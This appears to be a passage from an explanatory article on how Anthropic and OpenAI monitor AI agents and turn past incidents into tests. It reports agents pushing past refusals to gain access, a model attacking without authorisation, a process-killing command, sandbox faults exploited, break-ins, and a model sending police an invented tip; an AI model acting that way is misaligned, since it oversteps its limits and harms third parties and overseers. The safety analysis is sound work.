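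| Anthropic: offline monitoring of most internal use of agents | After the action | Judgment until someone acts on a flag |
| OpenAI: tests built from observed failures | Before a model gets wider access | Source for that decision |
| OpenAI: monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it | After the actions it has read, before the next ones | Informative if the user or the developers correct the cause |

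Monitors that act during a run can't prevent the first bad action, but they can prevent the ones that follow. The Medicare agent was refused several times before it gained access. A monitor that reads the whole run could pause it when a series of refusals is followed by a new approach, even if each request looks ordinary. OpenAI's post is about the internal use of one model, so the monitor it describes may never have covered runs like that one.

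Anthropic also made some changes that aren't inspections. It moved its riskiest exercises to stronger isolation, which limits the influence of mistakes in Tsuda's sense. It also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Such instructions work only if the model follows them, just as the factory's exhortations worked only if the workers did. They may still help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

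### Turning past failures into checks

Both companies replayed old failures to test their new safeguards. OpenAI reports that its safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before and that it judged all the missed actions to be low severity, but it gives no counts. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

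Anthropic published further incidents on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's blocking tools stopped all of these cases when tested on them. Stopping every known case is a minimum requirement, since any check written after a failure should catch that failure.

A test built from a failure gives more information if the company can rerun it on new models. Anthropic modelled an exercise on the July incidents that has no solution within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The exact rates are uncertain because the testing software tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved had correctly concluded that they were in a simulation. But Anthropic now runs the exercise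 before it releases a model, whereas it had no such test when it released Mythos 5.

### Causes that nobody had thought to check

A pre-check can only test a condition that someone has thought of. An engineer preparing Anthropic's exercises might well have listed the internet connection, but seems less likely to have asked whether a made-up company shares its name with a real one, or whether the agent will look for other targets when the intended one is offline. People learned from transcripts that both mattered. The advice to confirm that an exercise has a solution comes from the second discovery.

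The October incidents included another such gap. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had flagged it as spam long before then and never passed it on, but Anthropic couldn't have learned from that what its instructions lacked.

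The results of a log search also depend on what people look for. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins. The milder incidents came to light only later that month, and the company said in October that it was still reviewing transcripts.

A log can also reveal an error before it causes any harm. In February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from other tasks. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had taught the model this habit. In August, the company ran its monitors over recent internal evaluations and found several faults in its sandbox setup that models had used. None of those runs had reached a system outside the sandbox, and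 Anthropic began repairing the faults.
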